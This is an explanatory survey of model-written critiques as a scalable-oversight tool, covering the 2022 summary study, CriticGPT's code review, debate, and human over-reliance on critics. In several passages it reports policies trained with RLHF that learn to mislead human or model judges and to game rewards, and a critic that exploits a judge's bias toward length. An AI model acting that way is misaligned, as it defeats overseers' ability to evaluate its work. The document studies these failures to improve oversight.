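# Model-written critiques, from an aid for human evaluators to a method of self-refinement

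## What a critique is and why oversight researchers wanted models to write them

In research on language models, a critique is a text in ordinary language that points out one or more flaws in an answer, such as a summary, a program or a reply to a question. Either a person or a model may have written the answer. A model that writes critiques acts as a critic, even when it wrote the answer itself. In 2022, a worry about how developers train models led researchers at OpenAI to train language models to write critiques that would help people evaluate model outputs. They also fed critiques back to the models, which used them to rewrite their own summaries.

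### Training on human judgement

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The first model, known as the policy, then attempts many tasks, and a learning algorithm adjusts it towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers use a reward model because the algorithm needs more rated attempts than people can usually supply. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) pointed out an advantage of this method, which is that people don't have to know how to do a task as long as they can tell whether it was done well.

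RLHF rewards answers that people rate as correct, even when they are wrong. If raters keep missing some kind of error, the reward model learns not to penalise it, and the policy may drift towards answers that look good but are wrong. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, call this a fundamental limit of RLHF. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect by giving people roughly three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that they accepted as right, rose by 24.1% on a reading-comprehension test and by 18.3% on programming problems. Evaluators with several hours per answer would presumably have caught more errors, but paying for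 that much time would be too expensive.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike, by then at OpenAI, described the problem using two curves. The difficulty of the tasks that models take on rises as AI progresses, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the curves cross. Researchers call the problem of giving models reliable feedback beyond that point scalable oversight, or amplified oversight, the name Bridgers, Jain and colleagues prefer in *Human-AI Complementarity*. For tasks far past that point, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of work "beyond human scale". One could judge an economic policy by watching growth for several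 years, but a model would learn very slowly from such late feedback.

### Letting a model help the judge

If people can't evaluate an answer unaided, researchers can give them an assistant trained on a task that people can evaluate. For a model that writes fantasy novels, for example, Leike and colleagues imagined assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, so that the evaluator doesn't have to read the whole book.

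Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, chose critiques. Their reason was the danger just described, a policy that exploits the blind spots of its judges. A critic as capable as the policy might point out what a hurried reader would let through. They did not compare critiques with other kinds of help, so the choice rests on that argument. They split the work into six tasks, with Q for a question, A for an answer and C for a critique:

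| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Answer (the base task) | Q | A |
| Critiqueability | Q, A | Yes or no: does the answer contain a flaw? |
| Critique | Q, A | C |
| Helpfulness | Q, A, C | Yes or no: is the critique valid and useful? |
| Direct refinement | Q, A | A new A that improves on the old one |
| Conditional refinement | Q, A, C | A new A that addresses the critique |

In the worked example, the task is to summarize a story's setting. The narrator describes a quiet king who gives no orders and does every job himself, and ends by thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The answer describes a medieval kingdom whose good and active king is the main character. It is critiqueable because it omits that the setting is a video game. The critique, which counts as helpful, is that the answer should mention this. The conditional refinement uses the critique to insert "in the video game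 Minecraft" after the medieval kingdom, and leaves almost everything else unchanged. A direct refinement would have started from the same answer without the critique.

A judge could have passed the original summary because it reads well and most of the story supports it. Once the critique has mentioned a video game, the judge only has to look at the last line.

Saunders and colleagues made the critic produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, so they also needed the two yes-or-no tasks. They scored each task from the model's probabilities as Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]). The critiqueability score can determine whether to ask for a critique, and the helpfulness score whether to keep it. They asked the contractors who wrote example critiques to raise one issue at a time and to be specific, so "This answer could be better" was not acceptable. During the collection of critiques, an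 answer counted as flawless if and only if the contractor wrote no critique of it. The label therefore depended on people's ability to find flaws, even though doubts about that ability had motivated the project.

### Checking a flaw and finding one

Ordinary RLHF already relies on the general assumption, stated by Leike and colleagues, that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". The proposal to use critiques also assumes that checking a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. For example, someone who could neither draft a contract nor judge whether one is sound may still be able to confirm that clause 9 contradicts clause 4 when shown both clauses.

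Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, expressed the gain through an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Treat the judge as a fast procedure H that returns yes or no. With no assistant, the judge can supervise questions of the form

∃x H(q, x),

meaning that there is an answer x to question q which the judge can recognise as good. This corresponds to the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. With a critic the form becomes

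∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

meaning that there is an answer x which the judge still accepts whatever critique y the critic brings against it. That class is one level above NP. The analogy grants two things that real systems may lack: the critic finds the most damaging y there is, and H stays fast with y in view. The second is the assumption over again, in symbols, so the mathematics tells us what we would gain if it held and leaves open whether it does.

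Checking a reported bug in a program is usually easier than finding one. A reviewer working alone has to consider how every line handles every input that might reach it. If a critic names a line and an input on which that line does the wrong thing, the reviewer only has to read the line or run the program once. If the critic is mistaken, the reviewer has lost a few minutes. Leike used this example, and conceded that the critic might not find every bug. A reviewer who has confirmed three bugs knows that the program is flawed, but not whether there is a fourth. Running the program may also be unsafe. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's strategy, raises the possibility of code with a hidden malicious function, which nobody should run before reviewing it. The reviewer would then have to confirm even a flagged bug by reading alone.

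On policy questions, a critique can be about as hard to check as the answer it criticizes. Suppose someone asks how a country should cut its emissions, the answer recommends a carbon tax, and the critic objects that heavy industry would move abroad and world emissions would rise. To judge the objection, the reader needs a forecast of how firms respond to the tax, which is about as hard as the original question and may be a large part of it. Saunders and colleagues gave climate change as an example of this failure, because it leads to complex economic questions, which lead back to predictions about the climate. The critique may still be useful because it raises a consideration the reader could have overlooked, but it also gives them a second claim they can't check.

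*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a blog post, argues that checking seems easier than generating because people think of problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. This is a good objection to the general claim, but it has less force against critiques, because a critic can help even if no one can verify that an answer has no flaws. Critiques would do harm if people could not follow a true one or see through a false one. Barnes and Christiano reported a similar problem in 2020 from experiments with human debaters, where a debater on the wrong side could build an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater had no short rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises this as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

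Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the assumption on 32 annotators with five sets of 64 exam questions. At the first stage, annotators answered the questions. At the second, they saw two of these responses, assessed them and gave their own answer. At the third, they also saw two of these assessments. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66% to 83% and then to 91%. Each later stage draws on more people's work, so a fairer comparison is with a vote among people who only answered the questions, at equal total effort. That vote reached 82% on the mathematics. On civil-service exam questions it reached 84%, against 86% for the third stage, a difference of one or two questions. The later stages were not always quicker. The mathematics took about 15 minutes a question at every stage, while Chinese reading comprehension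 fell from 18 minutes to 10. The study gives the assumption moderate support on questions that have a known answer, where one would expect it to do well.

### Scores, corrections and debates

Unlike a numerical score, a critique has to name something in the answer that the judge can check. A discriminator, a model that scores whether an answer is flawed without saying why, may be very accurate, but the judge can't see what its score is based on. It may also be accurate for a bad reason. Saunders and colleagues suspected that a discriminator could recognise a particular contractor's writing style and mark down a summary because that contractor's work tended to have flaws.

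A corrected answer has a different drawback. It may be better than the original, but it doesn't identify what was wrong, so the judge has to compare the two texts and decide whether the changes are improvements. The correction can also fix one flaw and introduce another. A critique lets the judge check one claimed flaw at a time.

A debate includes both critiques and replies to them. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues based their hopes for the game on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, when asked where to go on holiday, the first model says Alaska and the second says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service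 takes only two weeks. The passport objection is a critique, and a judge who saw only that objection would have chosen wrongly.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by way of critiques. They first imagined a system trained "to both give answers and point out flaws in answers", then noticed that the flaws it pointed out might themselves be flawed, and concluded that continuing this series of critiques leads to debate. Later in 2018, Christiano and colleagues proposed a cooperative version called iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then trains to reproduce the combined answer by itself. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues also proposed in 2018, each trained model helps people evaluate the next one. They suggested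 that one model could criticise another's plan for splitting up an evaluation by naming what the plan left out. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which announced the work of Saunders and colleagues, traced the approach to debate and recursive reward modelling.

All of these schemes were designed to get a usable training signal out of human judgement, but a critique can also be useful when no person reads it. In assisted evaluation, a contractor who reads the sentence about the video game checks the last line of the story and gives the summary a lower rating, which can then be used to train a reward model. A model that reads the same sentence instead writes a new summary that includes Minecraft, and if one model drafts, critiques and revises in a loop, the procedure is called self-refinement. The contractor needs a claim that they can check, and can reject a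 false one after spending some time on it. A critique given to a model is useful only if it makes the next answer better, so a true critique doesn't help if the model can't act on it, and a false one may spoil an answer that was right.

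## Whether critiques help people find flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues were the first to show that a model's critiques can help people evaluate its answers. Contractors looked for flaws in short summaries with or without critiques, and those with critiques found about 50% more. When someone had deliberately hidden a flaw in the summary, contractors found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. However, most of the extra flaws were minor omissions, and people can evaluate such summaries fairly well on their own.

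### A critic trained by imitation

The base task was to write a summary, at most a paragraph long, of one aspect of a text, such as a character's personality or a ministry's duties. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for about 2,000 texts, and their instructions ruled out topics that a reader could cover by searching for a keyword.

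The researchers first trained a language model to imitate the contractors' summaries. Contractors then wrote critiques of this model's summaries, and the researchers trained a new model to reproduce those critiques from the text, the question and the summary. Finally, contractors judged whether the new model's critiques were helpful. The final training set contained about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of helpfulness.

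One model learned all the tasks, so the same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques. Saunders and colleagues wanted to avoid a mismatch in ability, so that the critic could use anything the summarizer had learned that might reveal a mistake. But the model learned to critique by imitating contractors, so it was unlikely to produce a critique that none of them would have written. Reinforcement learning might remove this limit, and McAleese and colleagues used it two years later to train models to critique code.

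### With and without critiques

Each question in the experiment had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, one in good faith and one with a flaw that would be hard to detect. Six other contractors then looked for flaws. Two read each summary, one with critiques and one without. The texts were longer than those used in training because the researchers expected critiques to make more difference on longer texts.

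The contractors had to list as many different flaws as they could, reading only as much of the text as they needed. They had no time limit. They also rated the summary from 1 to 7 and marked each flaw's severity, from minor to critical.

In the assisted condition, the model wrote eight critiques of the summary, with different amounts of randomness so that they would vary. The researchers removed duplicates, ranked the rest by predicted helpfulness, and showed the score beside each one. A contractor who agreed with a critique could click a button to copy it into their own list and then edit it.

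Contractors copied most of the critiques in the assisted lists from the model, and edited only 15.3% of those. They copied about as many critiques as unassisted contractors wrote in total. With help, the share of model-written summaries that contractors criticised rose from 54% to 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. RLHF would train the reward model on these lower ratings.

Model-written critiques helped people find flaws, although contractors found even the best model's critiques helpful much less often than critiques by people. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques than smaller ones. A weak critic can be useful because the reader can ignore its bad suggestions, and one of eight attempts may mention something the reader overlooked. In one example, a story's narrator is looking for a coworker at a golf course, but a contractor's honest summary said that he was looking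 "at the court". The unassisted reader gave this summary a perfect 7, while the assisted reader copied a critique that pointed out the mistake and gave the summary a 5.

Critiques did not save much time. In an earlier trial, contractors without help found 0.74 flaws per summary in 6.3 minutes. With four critiques they found 1.06 in 5.8 minutes, and with eight they found 1.31 in 6.3 minutes. Highlighting quotations that supported each critique saved a little under a minute but did not increase the number of flaws found. Simply highlighting the longest stretch of words that a critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

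### Flaws planted on purpose

A longer list of critiques does not prove that contractors found more real flaws, because someone who reads eight plausible complaints may accept a few false ones. Accepting a false complaint about a good summary leaves the same record as accepting a true complaint about a bad one, since in both cases the contractor agrees that something is wrong and lowers the rating. To tell the two apart, the researchers needed summaries with a flaw they already knew about.

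The people who wrote the deliberately misleading summaries recorded the flaw they had planted in each, usually just one. One summary, about Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs, said that the ministry prevents crimes by judges, which the source text does not support. The unassisted reader missed this and complained about two omissions instead, while the assisted reader copied a critique that identified the error. The summary writers later checked whether each reader had found the planted flaw and judged whether each of the reader's critiques was valid.

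| Result on misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Critiques per summary that were valid and novel | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

The valid share hardly changed, which suggests that contractors did not catch more planted flaws simply by accepting every critique. Doing that would probably have let in many bad critiques and lowered the share. Each margin in the table is one standard error, so the rise from 27% to 45% is about two and a half times its own standard error if we treat the two groups as independent. That is fairly good evidence of a real effect, though its size remains uncertain. The increase in novel critiques is too small to distinguish from chance.

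Even with help, contractors missed more than half of the planted flaws. They also wrote more invalid critiques, because their lists grew longer while the valid share stayed level. The figures imply about 0.4 invalid critiques per summary with help, against 0.2 without. The validity check covered only the misleading summaries, not the model-written ones, so some of the rise from 54% to 78% could consist of invalid critiques.

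Leike, who worked on the study, later recommended planting flaws in answers as a general way to test scalable oversight, and credited the idea to William Saunders. Researchers want to test their methods on realistic tasks that people can't evaluate unaided, but they usually can't know the right evaluation for such tasks. If they damage an answer themselves, they know at least one of its flaws. They can then show either the original or the damaged version to people with and without an assistant, as in a randomised controlled trial.

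Members of Leike's audience raised two problems. The first was that planting flaws in an answer may leave traces, so an assistant could learn to recognise tampering instead of errors. Leike agreed that this could be hard to rule out, especially if one AI system plants the flaws and another looks for them. The second was that planted flaws might be easier to find than the ones models produce naturally. Leike accepted that people may plant flaws that aren't very difficult to find. But unassisted readers in this experiment missed almost three quarters of the planted flaws, so the flaws can't have been very obvious.

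*GenAudit* (2024) later found a gain of similar size in a test with machine-planted errors. GPT-3.5-turbo summarised articles and then inserted errors into its summaries. People checked 96 of these summaries, half of them with annotations from a tool that flags factual errors and cites evidence. They found 79.4% of the errors with the annotations and 62.2% without. This supports the idea that a model can direct people's attention to errors, but the annotations differed from critiques, and Leike's worry about machine-planted flaws applies here.

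### Minor omissions and an easy task

Contractors who saw critiques reported more flaws of every severity and type, but the largest increases were in minor flaws and in complaints that the summary had left something out. Such complaints can almost always be made, because a summary has to leave things out. For example, one model-written summary listed the responsibilities of the Isle of Man Treasury, and a reader who saw no critiques gave it a 7. A reader who saw critiques gave it a 5, copying one that said the summary should have mentioned that the Treasury is the government's finance department. The model had given this critique a helpfulness score of only 0.17. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that some of the critiques were nitpicks, so the lower ratings may partly reflect fussier readers.

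Apart from the planted flaws, the researchers had no objective standard for judging summaries or critiques. They relied on contractors, who agreed with each other about 75% of the time when comparing two critiques and about as often when comparing two summaries. This fits poorly with the argument that critiques are easier to judge than answers, although people may agree that two critiques are valid and still disagree about which is more helpful. Individual ratings could also be erratic. For example, one contractor marked an error in a summary as critical but still gave the summary a 7.

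The task was also easy. Contractors needed at most about ten minutes per summary, which left little room for critiques to help, and the researchers warned that the result might not carry over to harder tasks. Critiques would have more room to help on those tasks, but would probably also be harder to check. A critic can only help with flaws it can put into words, and the models in this study could recognise some flaws that they failed to explain.

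The critic had learned from critiques written by the same group of contractors it later assisted. Saunders and colleagues described this as using models to "bootstrap our labelers to be more careful". A contractor could have found most of these flaws with more patience, so the experiment mainly shows that critiques can make up for inattention. Scalable oversight also has to work for flaws that evaluators would miss no matter how carefully they looked.

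There is also less evidence that critiques help people choose the better of two answers, as RLHF often requires. The researchers tried this comparison task first, taking the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct choice. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement in a single evaluator's accuracy. Critiques written by the model produced a small improvement that could have been chance, and the researchers dropped the task because it needed too much labelling. They switched to listing flaws partly because they expected the effect of critiques to be easiest to measure there. They did not train a policy on the assisted ratings, so the study does not show whether better evaluations would have led to better summaries.

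### Early reactions

OpenAI announced the result in June 2022 as a proof of concept and said it needed to study much harder tasks. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) cited the experiment to support a plan to train models that help people evaluate other models. It also warned that such assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. For example, a critic that flags omissions too often might lead thousands of raters to mark down short summaries, and a policy trained on their ratings would learn to write longer ones.

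Paul Christiano, who had co-written the proposals for debate and iterated amplification and had worked with the OpenAI team, thought the paper was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI outputs in a realistic setting. He considered this kind of help a critical step in the most realistic plans for aligning powerful systems. He found the test with planted flaws most convincing and expected critiques to help with natural errors too, though this would be much harder to measure. He also gave some weight to the finding that critiques helped the model revise its own summaries.

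But Christiano thought the benefit was small. One typical critique was that a summary of a cricket tournament should mention the winner, and he pointed out that it was unclear how much detail a summary of that length should include. He was also not fully satisfied with how the study controlled for time. He saw the result as a promising early sign but not yet convincing evidence that the approach would work for alignment in practice, and he expected someone to get a much clearer result soon.

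## CriticGPT and the review of model-written code

In June 2024, two years after the study of summaries, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. It caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, and contractors who used it wrote more complete reviews. The task was more realistic than criticising summaries because the questions and answers came from ChatGPT's training data. It was also harder, and contractors working alone took a median of about 50 minutes to review one answer, compared with about ten minutes at most for a summary. Code also suits this research because people can agree more easily on whether a bug is real than on whether a summary should have mentioned another detail.

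CriticGPT is a GPT-4-family model. It reads a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer. The 2022 critic learned by imitating critiques that contractors had written, but CriticGPT learned through RLHF, so contractors mainly had to judge critiques rather than write them.

### Planting the bugs

McAleese and colleagues selected ChatGPT answers that were at least half Python code and kept the largest block of code from each. For most of the training data, a contractor then edited the code to insert a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had just found it in a code review. The researchers call this tampering.

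In the paper's illustration, a user asks for a function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's answer creates a new empty list n times:

`return [[] for _ in range(n)]`

The contractor changes this to:

`return [[]] * n`

For n = 3, both versions print as three empty lists, so a quick test would not reveal the difference. But the altered version contains three references to a single list. If a program later adds a name to the first list, the name also appears in the other two. The contractor records this as the bug that a good critique should mention.

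The researchers also gave contractors a critic model and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both models and the researchers to find. They replaced the critic twice during the project, so many of the later bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

Leike's audience had worried that planted flaws might leave traces that a model could learn to recognise. To check, the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers performed poorly, and performance improved smoothly with size, which suggests the alterations left no easily detectable trace.

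Contractors would have found critiques of unmodified answers difficult to judge, although collecting them would have been cheaper. Many answers contain no serious bug, so criticising them teaches the model little. When an answer does contain one, a contractor who hasn't noticed it can't tell that a critique has missed it, and may prefer the critique that reads better. In the list example, the contractor knows about the shared list, so they can easily see that a critique mentioning it is better than one complaining that the function name `n_lists` is not very descriptive.

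The data support this explanation. Two contractors comparing the same pair of critiques agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug, and often disagreed about critiques of ordinary low-rated answers. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any tampered code. These critics did far worse on both planted and natural bugs, although GPT-4, rather than people, did the scoring. The researchers suspect that the less consistent ratings produced a worse reward model.

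### From rankings to a critic

After planting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it named the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques but occasionally judged a model's to be more helpful.

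As in ordinary RLHF, the researchers trained a reward model on the overall rankings, then used a standard algorithm called PPO to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

They added one more step, a search that runs whenever someone requests a critique. The program inserts the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the model to pick out a passage and comment on it. It does this four times, and the reward model selects the best two of the four results. The program then forces each of these to continue with another quotation, again in four different ways, which gives eight longer critiques. After four rounds it has produced 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and it chooses the one with the highest value of

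reward score + λ × number of highlighted passages.

The weight λ determines how much each comment adds to a critique's total score. Suppose that a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with four comments has a score of 0.7. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, and the search returns the shorter critique. If λ is 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.5, and it returns the longer one. The researchers tried four values of λ, which gave averages of two to five highlighted passages, and used the value that gave an average of four for most of their results. They can change λ without retraining the critic.

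### Critics against paid reviewers

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on two sets of buggy code. One contained planted bugs that they had kept out of the training data. The other contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had noticed. The natural bugs were more realistic but easier to find, since a person had already caught them all. The planted bugs were also more severe on average.

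The human reviewers came from the group of contractors who produce ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and consult reference manuals. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did an ordinary version of ChatGPT with a prompt asking for a critique. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. On planted bugs they preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in more than 80% of cases. On natural bugs the preference was weaker:

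| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

The study's headline figure of 63% is described as a preference over human critiques in the paper's abstract, but as a preference over ChatGPT's critiques in OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). Both are correct because the two results are almost equal.

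The researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes didn't know a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. McAleese and colleagues thought that some people could surely beat these models. The result therefore applies to the people who supply the ratings for RLHF, who are the relevant group for improving those ratings. It doesn't show that the models were better than expert programmers.

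Training on critiques made CriticGPT much better at catching planted bugs. Extrapolating from models of different sizes, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many of them as CriticGPT did without the search. They called this estimate naive, and it applies to the kind of bug that CriticGPT had trained on. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search could be less thorough than ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT had received more training. CriticGPT was both more thorough and more accurate than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale. Another reason was that CriticGPT had become more cautious and had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

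### Precision and recall

A critic that makes more claims will catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues compared this with the trade-off between precision, the share of a critic's claims that are true, and recall, the share of real flaws it finds. Among their models, those that invented more problems also tended to catch more real bugs.

In one example, a user asked for a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`, and the answer checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out a real security hole: a file in a similarly named directory, such as `/safedir_old`, would also pass the check. But it also complained that the function opened files only for reading, though nothing in the request made that a problem, and that printing an error message could expose sensitive details. The researchers acknowledged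 that CriticGPT had overstated these issues. In its critique of a short encryption program, at least one comment described a bug that did not exist.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost the reader. Trębacz, who devised the search for CriticGPT, later worked on a code reviewer for OpenAI's programmers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the value of showing a comment as

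P(correct) × C(saved) − C(verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm).

Here P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, C(saved) is the loss that a correct comment prevents, C(verification) is the effort of checking it, and C(false alarm) is the further loss if it is wrong. Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is worth showing if its chance of being right is above about 21%. If the flaw would have wasted only five minutes, showing the comment gains nothing even when it is certainly right, so accurate nitpicks can make a critic worse.

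For programmers, Trębacz and colleagues chose precision over recall, because people stop using a reviewer that keeps interrupting them with false alarms. For automated checks during training, they prioritized recall and accepted some oversensitivity. The best balance is less clear when a person reads the critiques to rate answers for RLHF. McAleese and colleagues said the ideal experiment would collect a separate set of ratings at each level of precision and recall and train on each set, but this would be too expensive.

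### A person and a critic together

To study assisted review, the researchers gave contractors a form pre-filled with CriticGPT's critique. Contractors could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often edited them or added new ones.

The assisted contractors wrote much more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews also contained more nitpicks and invented problems, because some of CriticGPT's false claims got through. Compared with CriticGPT working alone, the teams invented fewer problems but did not produce more complete reviews. This fits with how they used the form, since a contractor can remove false claims by deleting comments but has to find something the critic missed to make the review more complete. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, likewise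 found that professional developers who started from a GPT-4 review mostly looked at the places it had flagged.

Changing λ in the search trades completeness for accuracy, whereas teams of a person and CriticGPT made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone at a similar level of completeness. Raters did not clearly value this. They preferred team reviews to unassisted ones 60.4% of the time, which is no better than CriticGPT's own 62.8%. OpenAI announced that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time", but this is how often another contractor preferred their reviews, not a measure of how many bugs they caught.

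### A second look at flawless answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT without the search on a large number of ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated as flawless. Most of these had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated answers previously rated flawless without seeing critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings in only 6% of cases.

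The two percentages don't isolate the effect of reading a critique. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and these were probably worse than average, so contractors might have downgraded more than 6% of them without any help. Isolating the effect would have required contractors to rate the same flagged answers without seeing the critiques. The result also depends on contractors' judgement, since nobody had planted flaws in these answers.

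Even so, the experiment found hundreds of apparent errors in data that OpenAI had been using for training, and it showed that a critic trained on code could be useful for other tasks. A company that can check only some of its ratings could start with the answers a critic has flagged. Ranking the critiques by their reward scores made this checking more efficient, because critiques with high scores were more likely to identify a real problem and less likely to contain an invented one.

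### Short programs and artificial bugs

The programs in the study were short. The altered answers averaged about 400 tokens, or word fragments, and 95% had 660 or fewer. CriticGPT saw a single piece of code and could not explore the other files of a larger project. It also attached each comment to one passage, although a complex bug may arise from several lines that are each harmless alone. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had influenced their methods but was not suitable for practical deployment. They gave their later reviewer access to the whole project and let it run code.

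Another limit is that people plant different bugs from the ones models produce by accident. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs instead, hoping these would look more like a model's usual mistakes. Later work indicates that telling a model to break something isn't enough. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent either insert a bug on purpose or add a feature, which sometimes broke the program by accident. Most of the deliberate bugs were errors in keeping track of a program's state or errors in copying or sharing data. The list example is of the second kind. The accidental bugs were more varied, closer to those in real projects, and harder to repair. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41.4% of them, compared with 54.6% of the deliberate ones.

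These bugs were used to train models that repair code, but Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem when training critics for mathematics. Critics trained on errors inserted by a model corrected solutions 49.0% of the time, compared with 55.1% for critics trained on critiques of ordinary solutions. Critics did best, at 58.3%, when the model that wrote their training critiques had a correct solution to compare with. The inserted errors were mostly simple arithmetic slips or confusions between variables. McAleese and colleagues had people plant the bugs and test each one against a critic, which may be why their method avoided this problem.

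### Whether better ratings produce better code

The purpose of scalable oversight is to train better and safer models, but McAleese and colleagues did not test whether CriticGPT helps with that. A test would have required training one policy on ratings from contractors who used CriticGPT and another on ratings from contractors who did not, then comparing the code each policy wrote. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy. They noted that the assumption could fail if the critic introduced consistent biases into the ratings, the danger OpenAI had warned of in 2022.

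In a smaller experiment, the researchers measured whether critiques help people choose the better of two programs. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that had passed all the tests and one that had failed. They had 20 minutes to decide which was correct and could not run the code. Critiques from an early model made no significant difference. The researchers suspected they had used too little computation on the critiques. They had sampled many solutions to find each pair, but only one critique per solution, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs. The study of summaries had also found no clear benefit in comparisons.

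There is some evidence that more careful ratings lead to a better reward model, which is the first step towards a better policy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an experiment in which human annotators filtered the comparisons used to train a reward model. This raised its average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. The experiment did not compare policies, and it does not show that critiques would give the same benefit.

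The closest test that trained a policy used a model in place of the human rater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution, while in another it also saw a critique from a critic rewarded for persuading it that the solution was wrong. Without critiques, the policy learned to deceive the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With critiques, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up through much more training. Training on the known correct answers gave 77.3%.

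This supports the assumption in a case where the solutions have definite answers and the judge is a model. But the result depended on a limit of 150 words per critique. In early trials without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text.

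## How people use and over-trust model critiques

Contractors who reviewed code with CriticGPT accepted some of the problems it had invented. This is an example of over-reliance, which means accepting false critiques or, more broadly, following a model into mistakes one would not have made alone. Under-reliance means rejecting true critiques. Useful reliance means accepting true critiques and rejecting false ones. Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where a person and a model working together judge more accurately than either does alone.

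### How a fallible critic helps or harms

Suppose a critic alleges one flaw in each of 100 answers and is right about 70 of them. Without the critic, a judge would notice 50 of the 70 real flaws and correctly clear 25 of the 30 sound answers. This invented example shows what happens when the judge reads the critiques:

| What the judge does | Real flaws recognised (of 70) | Sound answers cleared (of 30) | Correct judgements (of 100) |
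|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the critiques | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Accepts every critique | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Accepts 90% of true critiques and 80% of false ones | 63 | 6 | 69 |
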